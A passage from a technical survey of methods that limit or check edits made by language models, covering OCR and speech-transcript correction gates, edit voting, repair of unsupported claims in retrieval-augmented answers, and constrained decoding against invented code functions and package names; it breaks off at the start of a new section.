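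A second measure, the preference score, averages +1 for each passage that correction improved, −1 for each it made worse and 0 for each whose error rate stayed the same. The two measures can give conflicting results. One team's French output had a preference score of 0.60, so correction improved many more passages than it harmed, but the overall error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85% because the harmed passages worsened by more than the others improved.

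Before training the gate, Fonseca Cacho tested whether a model corrects better when it knows exactly where the errors are. This is an oracle experiment, since the marks come from the correct text and no real system would have them. The model was Qwen3-8B, with no extra training:

| Method | Character error rate | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.75% | 0 |
| Full rewrite | 2.47% | 0.42 |
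| One replacement for each marked error | 5.62% | −0.62 |
| Rewriting a short window around each error | 2.55% | 0.26 |
| Full rewrite, keeping only blocks that touch an error | 2.29% | 0.65 |
| Full rewrite, keeping only the other blocks | 2.92% | −0.32 |

Replacing one error at a time doubled the error rate, even though the model was given about 300 characters of context on either side and could not change anything outside the marks. There were 13,167 marked errors. The program discarded 5,229 answers because they were too long or lacked the required tags, and another 4,677 repeated the scanned text unchanged. Of the 3,261 answers that changed something, only 331 were right, and 970 repeated the scanned text and then copied some of the words after it, so those words appeared twice.

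In the window version, the model rewrote up to 40 characters on either side of an error, and the program kept only the changes inside the marks. This stopped the copying but still gave a higher error rate than an unrestricted rewrite. Filtering the full rewrite worked better than either. The marks had helped the model little while it was writing, but when the program used them afterwards to reject changes, the error rate fell from 2.47% to 2.29%.

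This suggests letting such a model rewrite the whole passage and limiting the changes afterward. But the evidence that single replacements fail comes from one model and one prompt, and 40% of the answers failed on length or format, so the experiment partly measures how well a small model follows instructions. On a sample of 100 passages, the larger Qwen3-32B did slightly better with windows (2.58%) than with an unfiltered rewrite (2.84%), though the filtered rewrite did much better than both (1.78%). Models trained to edit marked places, such as Huang and Wang's speech editor, can also do well.

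### Five rewriters

For the main test, Fonseca Cacho fixed the gate and its threshold in advance and ran them on 590 passages. The last column shows what a chooser that knew which blocks were helpful would have achieved with the same rewrite:

| Rewriter | Without gate | With gate | Helpful blocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.84% | 1.53% | 1.34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.46% | 1.19% | 0.95% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 1.40% | 1.14% | 0.90% |
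| Mistral Small 24B | 1.58% | 1.16% | 0.86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.49% | 1.06% | 0.77% |

The uncorrected text had an error rate of 2.26%. All five rewriters improved on both measures, including Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-72B, whose output was not in the gate's training data. The gate achieved between half and two-thirds of the perfect chooser's reduction.

The gate helped most on text that already had few errors. On 30 pages of old German books with an error rate of 0.40%, Qwen3-32B's rewrite made 29 pages worse and raised the error rate to 1.19%. With the gate, the error rate was 0.34%, slightly better than with no correction.

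A gate cannot add repairs that the rewriter missed, so a rewriter that proposes more repairs can be the better choice even if its raw output contains more errors. On the development passages, Mistral Small's raw output had a higher error rate than Qwen3-32B's (2.51% against 2.20%). But Mistral Small proposed twice as many helpful changes as Qwen3-8B, and after the gate removed the harmful changes, its error rate was 1.33%, among the lowest.

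On French newspapers, the gate raised the error rate for four of the five rewriters by 0.12 to 0.23 percentage points because it rejected too many good changes. This was the only one of the eight test sets without development passages.

The probability the rewriter gave a change was a poor guide to whether the change helped. When Fonseca Cacho tried accepting changes based on this probability alone, a helpful change scored above a harmful one only about 62% of the time, compared with about 95% for the trained gate. Removing these probabilities from the gate's input barely changed the error rate on the test passages.

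### Why the competition winner got worse

Because the gate can work from the two texts alone, Fonseca Cacho could also apply it to the outputs that the competition teams had published:

| Team and run | Published | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| BnF-Mistral, run 1 (winner) | 0.50% | 0.65% |
| BnF-Mistral, run 3 | 0.71% | 0.77% |
| BnF-Mistral, run 2 | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| BLOCR | 1.06% | 0.96% |
| L3i, run 1 | 1.76% | 1.57% |
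| Zakaria-ENSIAS | 2.09% | 1.21% |

The accept-or-reject step raised the winner's error rate by almost a third. Zakaria-ENSIAS achieved the largest improvement with only a crude check on its output. According to Ehrmann and colleagues, the system accepted any rewrite between 0.35 and 2.8 times the length of the source.

The winning team, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, had already removed many bad changes. It trained a 24-billion-parameter model further on about 80 billion tokens, mainly from historical documents, and then fine-tuned it on corrections. A judging step flagged output that seemed to contain invented, missing or overcorrected text, and the system retried flagged output up to three times. The share of flagged output fell from 42% to 6%.

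Some arithmetic shows why a gate costs more as the rewriter improves. Let q be the share of changes that are good, a the share of bad changes that the gate rejects and b the share of good changes that it rejects by mistake. If all changes are the same size, the gate helps when

a × (1 − q) > b × q

A gate that rejects 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones can still reject more good changes than bad if the rewriter is good enough. If 70% of the rewriter's changes are good, the gate rejects 24 bad changes and 7 good ones out of every 100. If 95% are good, it rejects 4 bad changes and 9.5 good ones. The gate is equally accurate in both cases, but the better rewriter makes fewer bad changes for it to reject. This gate rejects equal numbers of good and bad changes when about 89% of the rewriter's changes are good.

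A lower threshold would reject fewer good changes, and Fonseca Cacho had chosen the threshold using less accurate rewriters. But in later experiments on held-out training data, varying the threshold by language, amount of editing or an estimate of the system's confidence worked no better than using a single threshold.

With the gate, the winning run's preference score rose even though its error rate got worse. Most of that gain came from the nearly clean German pages, where the run had raised the error rate from 0.40% to 0.54% and the gate reversed some of its changes. An archive that mainly wants to avoid making good pages worse could therefore still find the gate useful.

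### Separating the gate from fine-tuning and pooling

Fonseca Cacho later combined a retrained gate with stronger rewriters and reached an error rate of 0.69%, level with the second-best competition run and behind the winner. The gate accounted for only a small part of this improvement. Qwen2.5-72B started at 1.48%. Fine-tuning lowered the error rate to 0.96%, adding the gate lowered it to 0.85%, and pooling Qwen's changes with those of three other fine-tuned rewriters lowered it to 0.69%. The gate made a larger difference when applied to the same model without fine-tuning, lowering the error rate by 0.43 percentage points instead of 0.11.

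Pooling lets several rewriters propose changes to the same passage. If only one rewriter proposed a change, the program accepted it only if the gate scored it at least 0.78. For two rewriters the threshold was 0.31, and for three or four it was 0.01, so agreement among the rewriters almost replaced the gate's judgement. The experiment does not show how much the gate contributed within the pool.

A final test used a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. After fine-tuning, its error rate was 0.72% without the gate and 0.71% with it, not a significant difference. Accepting only the helpful blocks would have given 0.52%. The rewrite still contained harmful changes, but the gate could not identify them well enough. Fonseca Cacho advises more caution about these later results, because the first test scores had influenced what to build next.

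The whole project took about 35 hours of GPU time, so an archive without the resources to train on 80 billion tokens could do the same. However, the scores mainly show that the text becomes easier to search, not that it matches the printed page.

### Voting on edits

Agreement between rewrites can also be the only test of an edit. Goto and colleagues take eight rewrites from one model and keep an edit if at least τ of them contain it. They choose τ separately for each test set, using other sentences with known corrections. Otherwise, the method needs no training.

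The threshold strongly affects which edits are accepted. If the model makes a certain edit in 90% of its rewrites, the chance that all eight contain it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For an edit that it makes half the time, the chance is only 0.4%. With a threshold of six, the chances are 96% and 14%. Requiring all eight to agree removes nearly all the inconsistent edits, but also many that the model makes quite consistently.

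These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in English. The figures before each arrow come from its single most likely rewrite:

| Text | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (few errors) | 8 | 19.8% → 37.9% | 61.5% → 33.1% | 22.9 → 36.9 |
| Learners' essays (BEA-2019) | 6 | 52.3% → 66.9% | 61.6% → 51.5% | 54.0 → 63.1 |
| Learners' sentences, fluent correction (JFLEG) | 3 | 65.6% → 67.2% | 59.8% → 59.2% | 64.3 → 65.4 |

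Voting helped most where the text had few errors. On the web pages it nearly doubled precision, but it also lost almost half of the correct edits.

Goto and colleagues also tried keeping the one complete rewrite that agreed best with the other seven. For Llama on BEA-2019, this lowered F0.5 from 54.0 to 52.1. If every rewrite contains an unwanted change, choosing a whole rewrite always keeps one, while voting on edits can combine the good parts of several. For Qwen3-8B the gap was smaller, with 66.2 for the best whole rewrite and 68.7 for voting. Both of this small model's scores on the test are higher than the 64.9 that Karpo and Chernodub cite for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an instruction to make minimal edits.

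Across nine test sets in seven languages, voting mostly helped more when the text had fewer errors. It improved all three models in Ukrainian, where a sentence needed about one word changed, but made all three worse in German, where a sentence needed almost three. Czech was an exception, since voting helped every model even though sentences needed more than two changes.

The method also did little for a model that other researchers had already trained to avoid overcorrection. That model's F0.5 rose by 1.3 points on BEA-2019 and fell by 0.2 on the web pages, while Llama's rose by 9.1 and 14.0. As with EditVeto, there were fewer bad edits left to remove.

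Voting also makes results less dependent on the prompt. Across ten prompts, it raised the average F0.5 on BEA-2019 from 43.9 to 50.7 and halved the spread between prompts. It requires eight rewrites of each sentence, and more than eight brought little further improvement.

Frequent edits were more often correct than rare ones, but a vote measures only how consistently the model makes an edit. In one example, Llama changed the British spelling "travelling" to "traveling" in at least four of eight rewrites. Raising the threshold removed that edit, but no threshold can remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

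### Overcorrecting on purpose

Since the accept-or-reject step can only remove changes, it makes sense to begin with a rewrite that finds as many errors as possible. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, asked GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can" in learners' sentences. They then gave the original and the overcorrected version to T5, a much smaller model, which wrote the final text.

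They trained T5 on two kinds of target. One was the full human correction. The other, the "recovered target", kept only those of GPT-3.5's changes that matched the human correction and restored the original everywhere else. This is what a perfect edit gate would produce. The results on BEA-2019 were:

| Output | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, overcorrecting | 51.9% | 69.4% | 54.6 |
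| T5, trained on full corrections | 73.9% | 69.7% | 73.0 |
| T5, trained on recovered targets | 78.2% | 63.4% | 74.7 |
| T5, trained on both | 78.0% | 67.8% | 75.7 |

Training on both targets removed most of the unwanted changes and lost less than two points of recall. Unlike a gate, T5 writes freely, so it can also fix errors that GPT-3.5 missed. But it can add errors that neither text contained, which means the method offers no bound like EditVeto's.

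The researchers then passed the outputs of GPT-3.5 and T5 to an existing selector, a system that scores each edit and keeps the best ones. Precision rose further, from 78.0% to 84.6%, while recall fell from 67.8% to 61.8%. F0.5 rose to 78.8.

General chat models did badly as the second corrector. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo received the original, the overcorrected version and a cautious one, with the differences marked. Their output had higher recall but lower precision than the overcorrected version, and was worse overall. Both models are old, so this is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that T5's training on which changes to undo mattered more than its size.

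### Using the recogniser's confidence

EditVeto's gate and a vote both judge changes from text alone. A speech recogniser can supply something more, because its confidence in each word depends partly on the recording. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, used this for people with dysarthria, a condition in which nerve or brain damage makes speech slurred or uneven. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 transcripts from speakers with Parkinson's disease and compared several ways of using the confidence scores:

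| Method | Shared sentences | Individual speech | Other database (TORGO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.64% | 9.94% | 10.83% |
| Correct every transcript | 4.69% | 10.56% | 20.01% |
| Correct if any word has low confidence | 4.55% | 9.87% | 10.73% |
| Correct if the whole sentence has low confidence | 8.08% | 9.94% | 10.73% |
| Show the scores to the model | 4.95% | 9.48% | 10.58% |

The figures are word error rates. The shared sentences are texts that many participants read aloud, so the model had probably seen many of them in training. That would explain why correcting everything worked so well on them. On the other two sets, correcting everything raised the error rate, almost doubling it on TORGO.

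Filtering by confidence score prevented that harm but helped little. The best result on TORGO is only 0.25 percentage points better than no correction, and the researchers report only the best threshold for each filter, which makes the filters look better than they are. The filters also apply to a whole transcript, so once one word falls below the threshold, the model can rewrite all the others.

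A model that is shown the recogniser's confidence scores can still change any word, but it sometimes chose better than a strict cut-off would. Without the scores, a model changed the correct "teased" to "asked", perhaps because forms of "ask" were about 60 times as common in its training data. With the scores, the model left "teased" alone because the recogniser's confidence in it was 0.99. It still corrected "trained" to "trading", although the confidence in "trained" was 0.96. A rule that protected every word above 0.9 would have blocked that correction.

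The scores mainly affected how often the model intervened. In individual speech, it changed 53% of the low-confidence transcripts and 19% of the high-confidence ones. But in both groups it improved about two transcripts for every one it made worse, so high confidence did not make its changes more reliable. The method is also sensitive to how a program calculates confidence. With another recogniser, Whisper, one setting lowered the error rate on TORGO recordings from 8.64% to 8.51%, and another raised it to 15.40%.

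Other systems look for uncertainty in the recogniser's alternative transcripts. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a prompt that tells the model to keep the words on which the alternatives agree and rewrite only the rest, but the model can ignore this instruction. *RECOVER* (2026), a system for correcting names and technical terms, uses a program to enforce its limits. The model can propose only replacements from a fixed list, such as "Cytiva" for "citeva". A rule-based check removes invalid proposals, then a second model compares the rest with all the alternative transcripts and accepts or rejects each. The program applies only the accepted edits.

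## Repairing unsupported statements and invented code

A language model's own output often needs correcting too. When a model answers a question about a document, it may add a date that the document doesn't contain, and when it writes a program, it may call a function that doesn't exist. The evidence for a correction lies outside the text, in the document or the software library, so a repair system has to compare each statement with that evidence before deciding what to change.

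### Deleting, quoting or rewriting a claim

Many search assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. This makes unsupported statements rarer but does not prevent them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of repairing such answers, using RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, replies to questions and descriptions of structured data in which people have marked the unsupported parts.

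A detector trained from the open model Llama 2 flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers. People had marked unsupported content in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, so the system never repaired them.

A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, each meant to be a single factual statement. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as the verifier. It read each claim together with the source and answered whether the source supported it. The score compares the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers:

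P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Claims that scored at least 0.5 stayed as they were. The other 3,014 went to one of three repairs:

- Deletion removes the claim.
- Extraction replaces the claim with the piece of source text that overlaps with it most, and deletes the claim if the replacement fails a check.
- Rewriting asks a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, for a corrected version. If that fails the check, the program tries extraction, and then deletion.

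The check determines whether an edit is accepted. It searches the edited text for numbers, dates and names that are absent from the source, and the verifier scores the text again.

One summary contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the 15 years but not the arrest date, and the verifier gave the whole claim a score of 0.00. The three repairs produced:

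| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | (nothing) |
| Extraction | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Rewriting | She could face 15 years in prison. |

Deletion lost a true and important fact because the splitter had left two facts in one claim, and the program could only remove both.

Extraction copies text from the source, which ensures that the replacement is supported but not that it belongs in the answer. In a description of a restaurant, the verifier gave a score of 0.01 to the claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." Rewriting shortened the claim to "The ambiance is classy and casual." Extraction replaced it with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The source supports that sentence, but it is about the menu, not the ambiance, and it replaces a compliment with a complaint. Under the study's measures, it still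 counts as text that the repair kept.

Three models then judged whether each complete answer still contained anything unsupported. The figure for text kept by extraction is a weighted average of the study's results for clean and faulty answers:

| | Original | Deletion | Extraction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Judged unsupported by Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
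| Judged unsupported by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged unsupported by Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content and kept the least text, while rewriting removed the least unsupported content and kept the most text. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, although the difference between extraction and rewriting is not statistically significant for Llama.

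Estimates of the effect's size varied widely between the judges. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen's ratings and by four according to Gemma's. Qwen was also the verifier, so some of its larger drop may reflect consistency with its own earlier decisions. All three judges were much stricter than the human annotators, and before any repair they flagged unsupported content in 74–98% of the 176 answers that the annotators had marked as clean. The ranking of the repair methods is therefore better supported than any of the percentages.

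The methods also differ less than their names suggest. Even the repair that preserved the most, which allowed rewriting, deleted more than half of the doubtful claims. The program accepted 913 rewrites and 459 pieces of source text, and it deleted the remaining 1,642 claims.

Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful, complete or fluent, so their results cannot show which repair is best. An empty answer would score perfectly because it would contain nothing unsupported. In one set of instructions, the model had written "Scroll down to the Default browser section", but the source called it the "Web browser" section. Deletion removed the step, which might leave a reader stuck, while rewriting corrected the name.

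### Why the program edited sound answers

The verifier flagged many claims that people had not marked as unsupported. The researchers could match 6,921 claims to the human markings. The verifier flagged 2,584 of these, of which people had marked only 1,035 as unsupported, a precision of 0.40. Its recall was 0.86. Deleting the flagged claims removed about three that people had not marked for every two that they had.

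A stricter threshold would not have solved this. If the program had repaired only claims with a score below 0.1, precision would have risen to 0.46 and recall would have fallen to 0.79. The verifier ranks claims fairly well. Given one marked and one unmarked claim, it scores the marked one lower about 88% of the time. But unmarked claims outnumber marked ones by almost five to one, so most of its flags are still wrong.

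As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited and left 74.6% of the text in the clean group. False alarms add up because an answer contains almost nine claims on average. Even with a much better verifier that wrongly flagged only 10% of sound claims, independently of one another, the system would edit about 60% of clean answers of that length.

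The 83.5% figure covers only clean answers that the detector had flagged by mistake. The detector did not flag the other 1,581 clean answers, so the whole system edited about 8% of the clean answers in the test. Some of those edits may also have removed unsupported statements that the annotators had missed. But this detector was the best of five training runs, and a typical one would probably have made more mistakes.

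### Correcting a claim in small steps

An older approach checks each small edit against the evidence. *Converge to the Truth* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes VENCE, which corrects a false sentence over 20 rounds. In each round, it chooses a word or name, favouring those with the most influence on a verifier's judgement. It then proposes inserting, deleting or replacing text there, using a version of T5 that takes the evidence as input.

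Each version x of the sentence gets a score, and lower is better:

E(x) = −log P(supported | x, evidence) − Σ log P(wᵢ | the other words) + distance(x, original)

The first term is small when the evidence supports the sentence, and the second is small when each word wᵢ fits its neighbours. The third counts the words that differ from the original, so it discourages unnecessary changes. The program accepts a proposed version x′ with probability

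min { 1, e^(E(x) − E(x′)) × g(x | x′) / g(x′ | x) }

where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current version is x. If the proposal is equally likely in both directions, the program always accepts an improvement. It accepts a version that scores one point worse 37% of the time. These backward steps help it escape from a version that no single edit can improve. At the end, it outputs the best version it has accepted.

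In one example, the system revised the false claim "One True Thing is a German film" by changing "a German film" to "a drama film" and then to "an American drama film", rejecting broken versions such as "One True Thing is an American."

Chen and colleagues trained VENCE without any pairs of false claims and corrections. It scored 53.6 out of 100 on SARI, which measures how well a system chooses the words to add, delete and keep. The best earlier system trained without such pairs scored 49.2, even with 20 attempts per claim and the same verifier to choose among them. When the researchers removed the verifier from VENCE's scoring formula, its SARI score fell to 39.8.

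Three students also judged the output for 100 claims. In their judgment, VENCE corrected the error in 74.7% of them, compared with 55.3% for the earlier system. Yet they judged similar shares of the two systems' sentences to be supported, 84.0% and 81.3%. The earlier system must often have written a supported sentence that did not fix the mistake.

Systems trained on about 20,000 false claims with their corrections did far better. With that many examples, the edit format had a small advantage over free rewriting on this task. T5, which rewrote the claims freely, scored 76.4, and EdiT5, a version that writes only the inserted text, scored 79.4. The models are small by current standards, and the claims are single sentences based on Wikipedia.

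### When a model criticises its own output

A simpler method is to ask a model to criticise its own answer and then revise it. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, tested this mainly on descriptions of pictures. One picture shows a person wakeboarding, with no boat in view. The model Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat, probably because boats and wakeboards often appear together. If the model rereads that description while checking the picture, the mention of a boat can bias the check.

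The researchers compared four methods with the same model:

| Method | Descriptions that mention an absent object | Similarity to human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Free-form criticism, then revision | 8.0% | 0.528 |
| Criticism based on separate lists of facts | about 7% | 0.603 |
| TIGER | 5.0% | 0.643 |

Free-form self-correction raised the rate of inventions by one percentage point, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The drop in similarity is clearer evidence that revision made the descriptions worse. Volcano, an existing method that also has the model write a critique, left the rate at 7.0% with Qwen2.5-Omni and lowered it from 6.0% to 4.0% with LLaVA-1.5.

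TIGER, the researchers' own method, keeps the description out of the model's reading of the picture. Before writing anything, the model lists the facts it can see, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as (trucks, count, 2). After writing the description, it lists the facts in the text without looking at the picture. A fixed formula then gives each claim in the description a risk score:

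risk = (1 − support) + λ × conflict

Support is high when the claim closely matches a fact from the picture. Conflict is high when the claim and a fact have the same subject and relation but different values, for example if the description mentions three trucks and the picture shows two. The weight λ sets how much conflict counts. The program selects the riskiest claims, and the model revises the description. This cycle repeats five times in the main test.

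A program selects the claims to revise by rule, but the model then rewrites the whole description, and the only safeguard for the other claims is an instruction in the prompt to leave them unchanged. The model can therefore produce any text that it could in ordinary free rewriting. The program also selects a fixed share of the claims in every round, so the model has to reconsider some of them even if the description has no errors.

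TIGER needed 12 calls to the model and 199 seconds per picture, compared with one call and 38.5 seconds for the original description. It also reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects by 38–67% for the newer models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In reports on five disasters, written from news, social media and photographs, precision rose from 0.65 to 0.96 and recall from 0.60 to 0.65, so the repair did not simply delete doubtful statements.

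### Looking up what a library contains

Invented code is easier to check than invented facts because a software library has an exact list of its functions. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that repairs Python code using these lists and no language model.

Suppose a model writes pd.read_exel('data.csv'). The name "pd" is the usual abbreviation for pandas, a library for working with tables, and pandas has no function called read_exel. The program first parses the code into a tree that shows every import, function call and argument. It then loads pandas and lists its functions. Since read_exel is not on the list, the program looks for the name with the smallest edit distance and finds read_excel, which differs by one letter. Because the file name ends in ".csv", another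 rule then replaces read_excel with read_csv. A third rule adds any missing import. For a given version of the library, the same code always gets the same repair.

Khati and colleagues tested the program on 200 short pieces of code that they had produced with GPT-5. Of these, 161 contained an error:

| Error | Cases | Detected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 48 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Mistyped function | 110 | 84.5% | 70.0% |
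| Function that doesn't suit the file or task | 3 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 161 | 87.6% | 77.0% |

The program raised no false alarms on the 39 correct pieces of code, a precision of 100%, and checked all 200 pieces in under 0.2 seconds. With only 39 correct pieces, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers also chose the faulty examples to represent the kinds of error their rules cover, so the program would probably fix a smaller share of the errors in everyday code.

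Some repairs failed because a list of real names doesn't show which function the task needs. In one case, the model wrote np.arrya, and the program changed it to np.array, the closest real name, but the task called for an average, which needed np.mean. The original code would have crashed, while the repaired line refers to a real function that does the wrong job, which is harder to notice.

These rules also don't cover invented parameters, although the study mentions them as a typical problem. A program could compare each parameter with the function's real definition in the same way, but the closest real parameter might not be the one the task requires, or the function might have no parameter for that purpose.

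Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested how well such checks work on a less selective set of errors. They used programs that six models had written for three collections of Python tasks. Between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used library features that don't exist. The methods tested included Mypy and Pyright, two widely used tools that check Python code without running it. Depending on the model and the tasks, automatic checking found 14–85% of the invented features.

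The researchers then examined 600 of these failures by hand to estimate the largest share that tools like Mypy and Pyright could detect in each of the three collections. They estimated 77% for DS-1000 (a collection of data science tasks), 70.5% for Odex and 48.5% for BigCodeBench.

Many of the remaining cases depend on something outside the code. A calculation may fail only because a column of the data mixes numbers and text. In other cases, the instructions are unclear. For example, some tasks mention a "dataset", and the model writes code for a table when the test supplies an array. A few failures come from faulty tests.

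Detecting errors was also easier than fixing them. The researchers asked o3-mini to rewrite the programs that had failed. Among Gemma 2 2B's programs for DS-1000, the share that ran rose from 47.2% to 77.9%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 5.9% to 9.7%. Among GPT-4's programs, the share that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, and the share that passed rose from 47.7% to 49.3%. Most of the programs that the repair got running still gave wrong results. Adding Pyright to the process did not help on these tasks, with 7.6% of Gemma's programs and 48.7% of GPT-4's then passing.

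### Blocking invented names in advance

Constrained decoding prevents an invention instead of repairing it. The model still writes one token at a time, but before each step a program works out which tokens could lead to permitted text and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For the text s written so far and a permitted token t, the new probability is

P_allowed(t | s) = P(t | s) / (sum of P(u | s) over all permitted tokens u)

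This works best when the list of valid names is complete. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to commands that install software packages. A model asked how to install Google's Protocol Buffers might suggest "google-protobuf", which is not in the Python package index. Such mistakes are a security risk because attackers can register a name that models often invent and publish harmful code under it.

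PackMonitor detects installation commands and allows only package names from an official list in them. The Python index has more than 700,000 packages, so the program converts the list in advance to a form it can search quickly. The share of invented packages fell to zero for all five models tested, including one that started at 11.6%, and each response took at most 0.3 seconds longer.

The guarantee covers only names in installation commands, and it means only that the package is on the list. The package may still be wrong for the task. If an attacker registers a harmful package under a name that models often invent before someone copies the index, that package will be on the list.

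*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares five decoding methods that do not consult a package list. One method reduced invented package names the most, but another gave the best balance between reducing them and recommending useful packages. When a prompt contained invented package names, the rate of invention rose by up to 58.1 percentage points, and none of the five methods consistently protected against this.

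Requests to web services have more parts that can go wrong, since each needs the right address, method (such as GET to read data or POST to send it) and arguments. Many services publish a specification that lists everything they accept. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) automatically turned such specifications into rules for constrained decoding. Once the model has chosen a method, the rules permit only addresses that accept it, and then only the arguments defined for that address. The model cannot finish the request until it has supplied every required argument.

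These are the averages for open models on 395 tasks, one for each operation offered by four services:

| What the model writes | Uses something not in the specification | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request, no constraint | 31% | 13% |
| Whole request, with constraint | 0% | 28% |
| Arguments only, no constraint | 39% | 26% |
| Arguments only, with constraint | 0% | 57% |

The averages leave out models that produced no runnable code. Several of those models did produce runnable code with the constraint, so the rows do not all cover the same models. Still, the constraint improved every model on these tasks. On 28 tasks from real programs, it also raised the average but made 6 of 23 models worse at writing whole requests.

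None of the requests were illegal, but 72% of the whole requests were still wrong. A request can follow the specification and still go to the wrong address or contain the wrong argument. The rules also cannot check the value of a variable that the program defined earlier. Among models that could write runnable code, the share of code that ran fell from 92% to 81% for whole requests. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the constraint may have pushed the models away from text they would normally write.

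Another approach is to put the relevant part of the specification in the prompt, without restricting what the model can write. This reduced invented addresses and methods by 82% and raised correctness for whole requests to 22%. It did not help with arguments, since the models tended to include optional ones simply because they were listed. One of these makes the response easier for people to read, which a program rarely needs.

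### Why blocking helped less with Python libraries

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also used constrained decoding, with rules that they had extracted from the documentation of Python libraries. The results were much less consistent. Across three small models and three collections of tasks, invented features became rarer in six of the nine comparisons and more common in three. The share of programs that passed the tests fell in six. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, the strongest of the three models:

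| Tasks | Programs with invented features | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 6.7% → 6.6% | 34.2% → 29.9% |
| Odex | 6.0% → 4.4% | 33.2% → 28.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 7.6% → 8.2% | 40.9% → 38.5% |

The rules let some invented code through because they recognise a library only by its name or usual abbreviation. If a program imports the tool CountVectorizer directly and uses it without the library's name, the rules do not check its parameters. In one such case, a model invented the parameter "punctuation_pattern". The rules can also exclude correct code. They treated tf.int32, a common number type in the machine learning library TensorFlow, as an error because the documentation they came from did not define it.

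Constraining a model to parameters that exist does not ensure that it chooses the right ones. When asked for a horizontal stem plot, a model without this constraint used a parameter that the plotting library didn't have. With the constraint, it used only real parameters, but the plot was still not horizontal.

Constrained decoding can also push a model towards a bad choice. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to calculate the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, another machine learning library. Older versions had a function called matrix_rank, which the newer version calls linalg.matrix_rank. The model gives the old name a probability of 57.44%, and the new name comes second at 19.21%. Since the old name is no longer valid, the constraint ought to lead to the new one.

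But the program checks one token at a time. The model starts with "matrix", which is permitted because other valid functions, such as matrix_power, start the same way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, and the program blocks it. The model cannot go back, so it has to finish the name another way, most likely as matrix_power, which performs a different calculation. The constraint raises the probability of matrix_power from 0.20% to 57.70%.

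Ideally, a constraint would rule out invalid texts and leave the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. For two valid texts s and s′, this means

P_allowed(s) / P_allowed(s′) = P(s) / P(s′)

AdapTrack approximates this by backtracking. When it finds that most of the probability after "matrix" led to a blocked name, it lowers the probability of choosing "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then usually returns to the start of the name and tries another token, which makes linalg.matrix_rank the most likely result.

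Li and colleagues tested this on functions that TensorFlow had moved to longer names, and on general programming tasks with rules about data types. These are the shares that Qwen2.5 Coder 7B got right on the first attempt:

| Test | No constraint | Constrained | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow functions, constructed examples | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| TensorFlow functions, files from GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
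| General programming (HumanEval) | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |

The gain on the first test is unusually large because the test was designed to expose the problem. But backtracking also helped on general programming, where the ordinary constraint did slightly worse than no constraint and the constraint with backtracking did better. Backtracking recovers the model's next-best valid choice, which is not always correct. On the GitHub files, about half of the answers were still wrong.

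A complete list of package names does not remove this risk. Many real packages have names that begin with "google-", so a model that starts to write "google-protobuf" could end up recommending an unrelated package. A test that counts only nonexistent packages would score that as a success.

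## The errors that remain under constraints

A program that can only delete words can still make a text false. Suppose the recogniser correctly transcribes the doctor's note as "patient denies chest pain". Deletion allows 16 outputs, including "patient chest pain", which means the opposite of what the doctor said.

A limit on edits rules out any output that the allowed edits can't produce, but it doesn't help the model choose among the remaining outputs.

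### How many outputs a limit leaves

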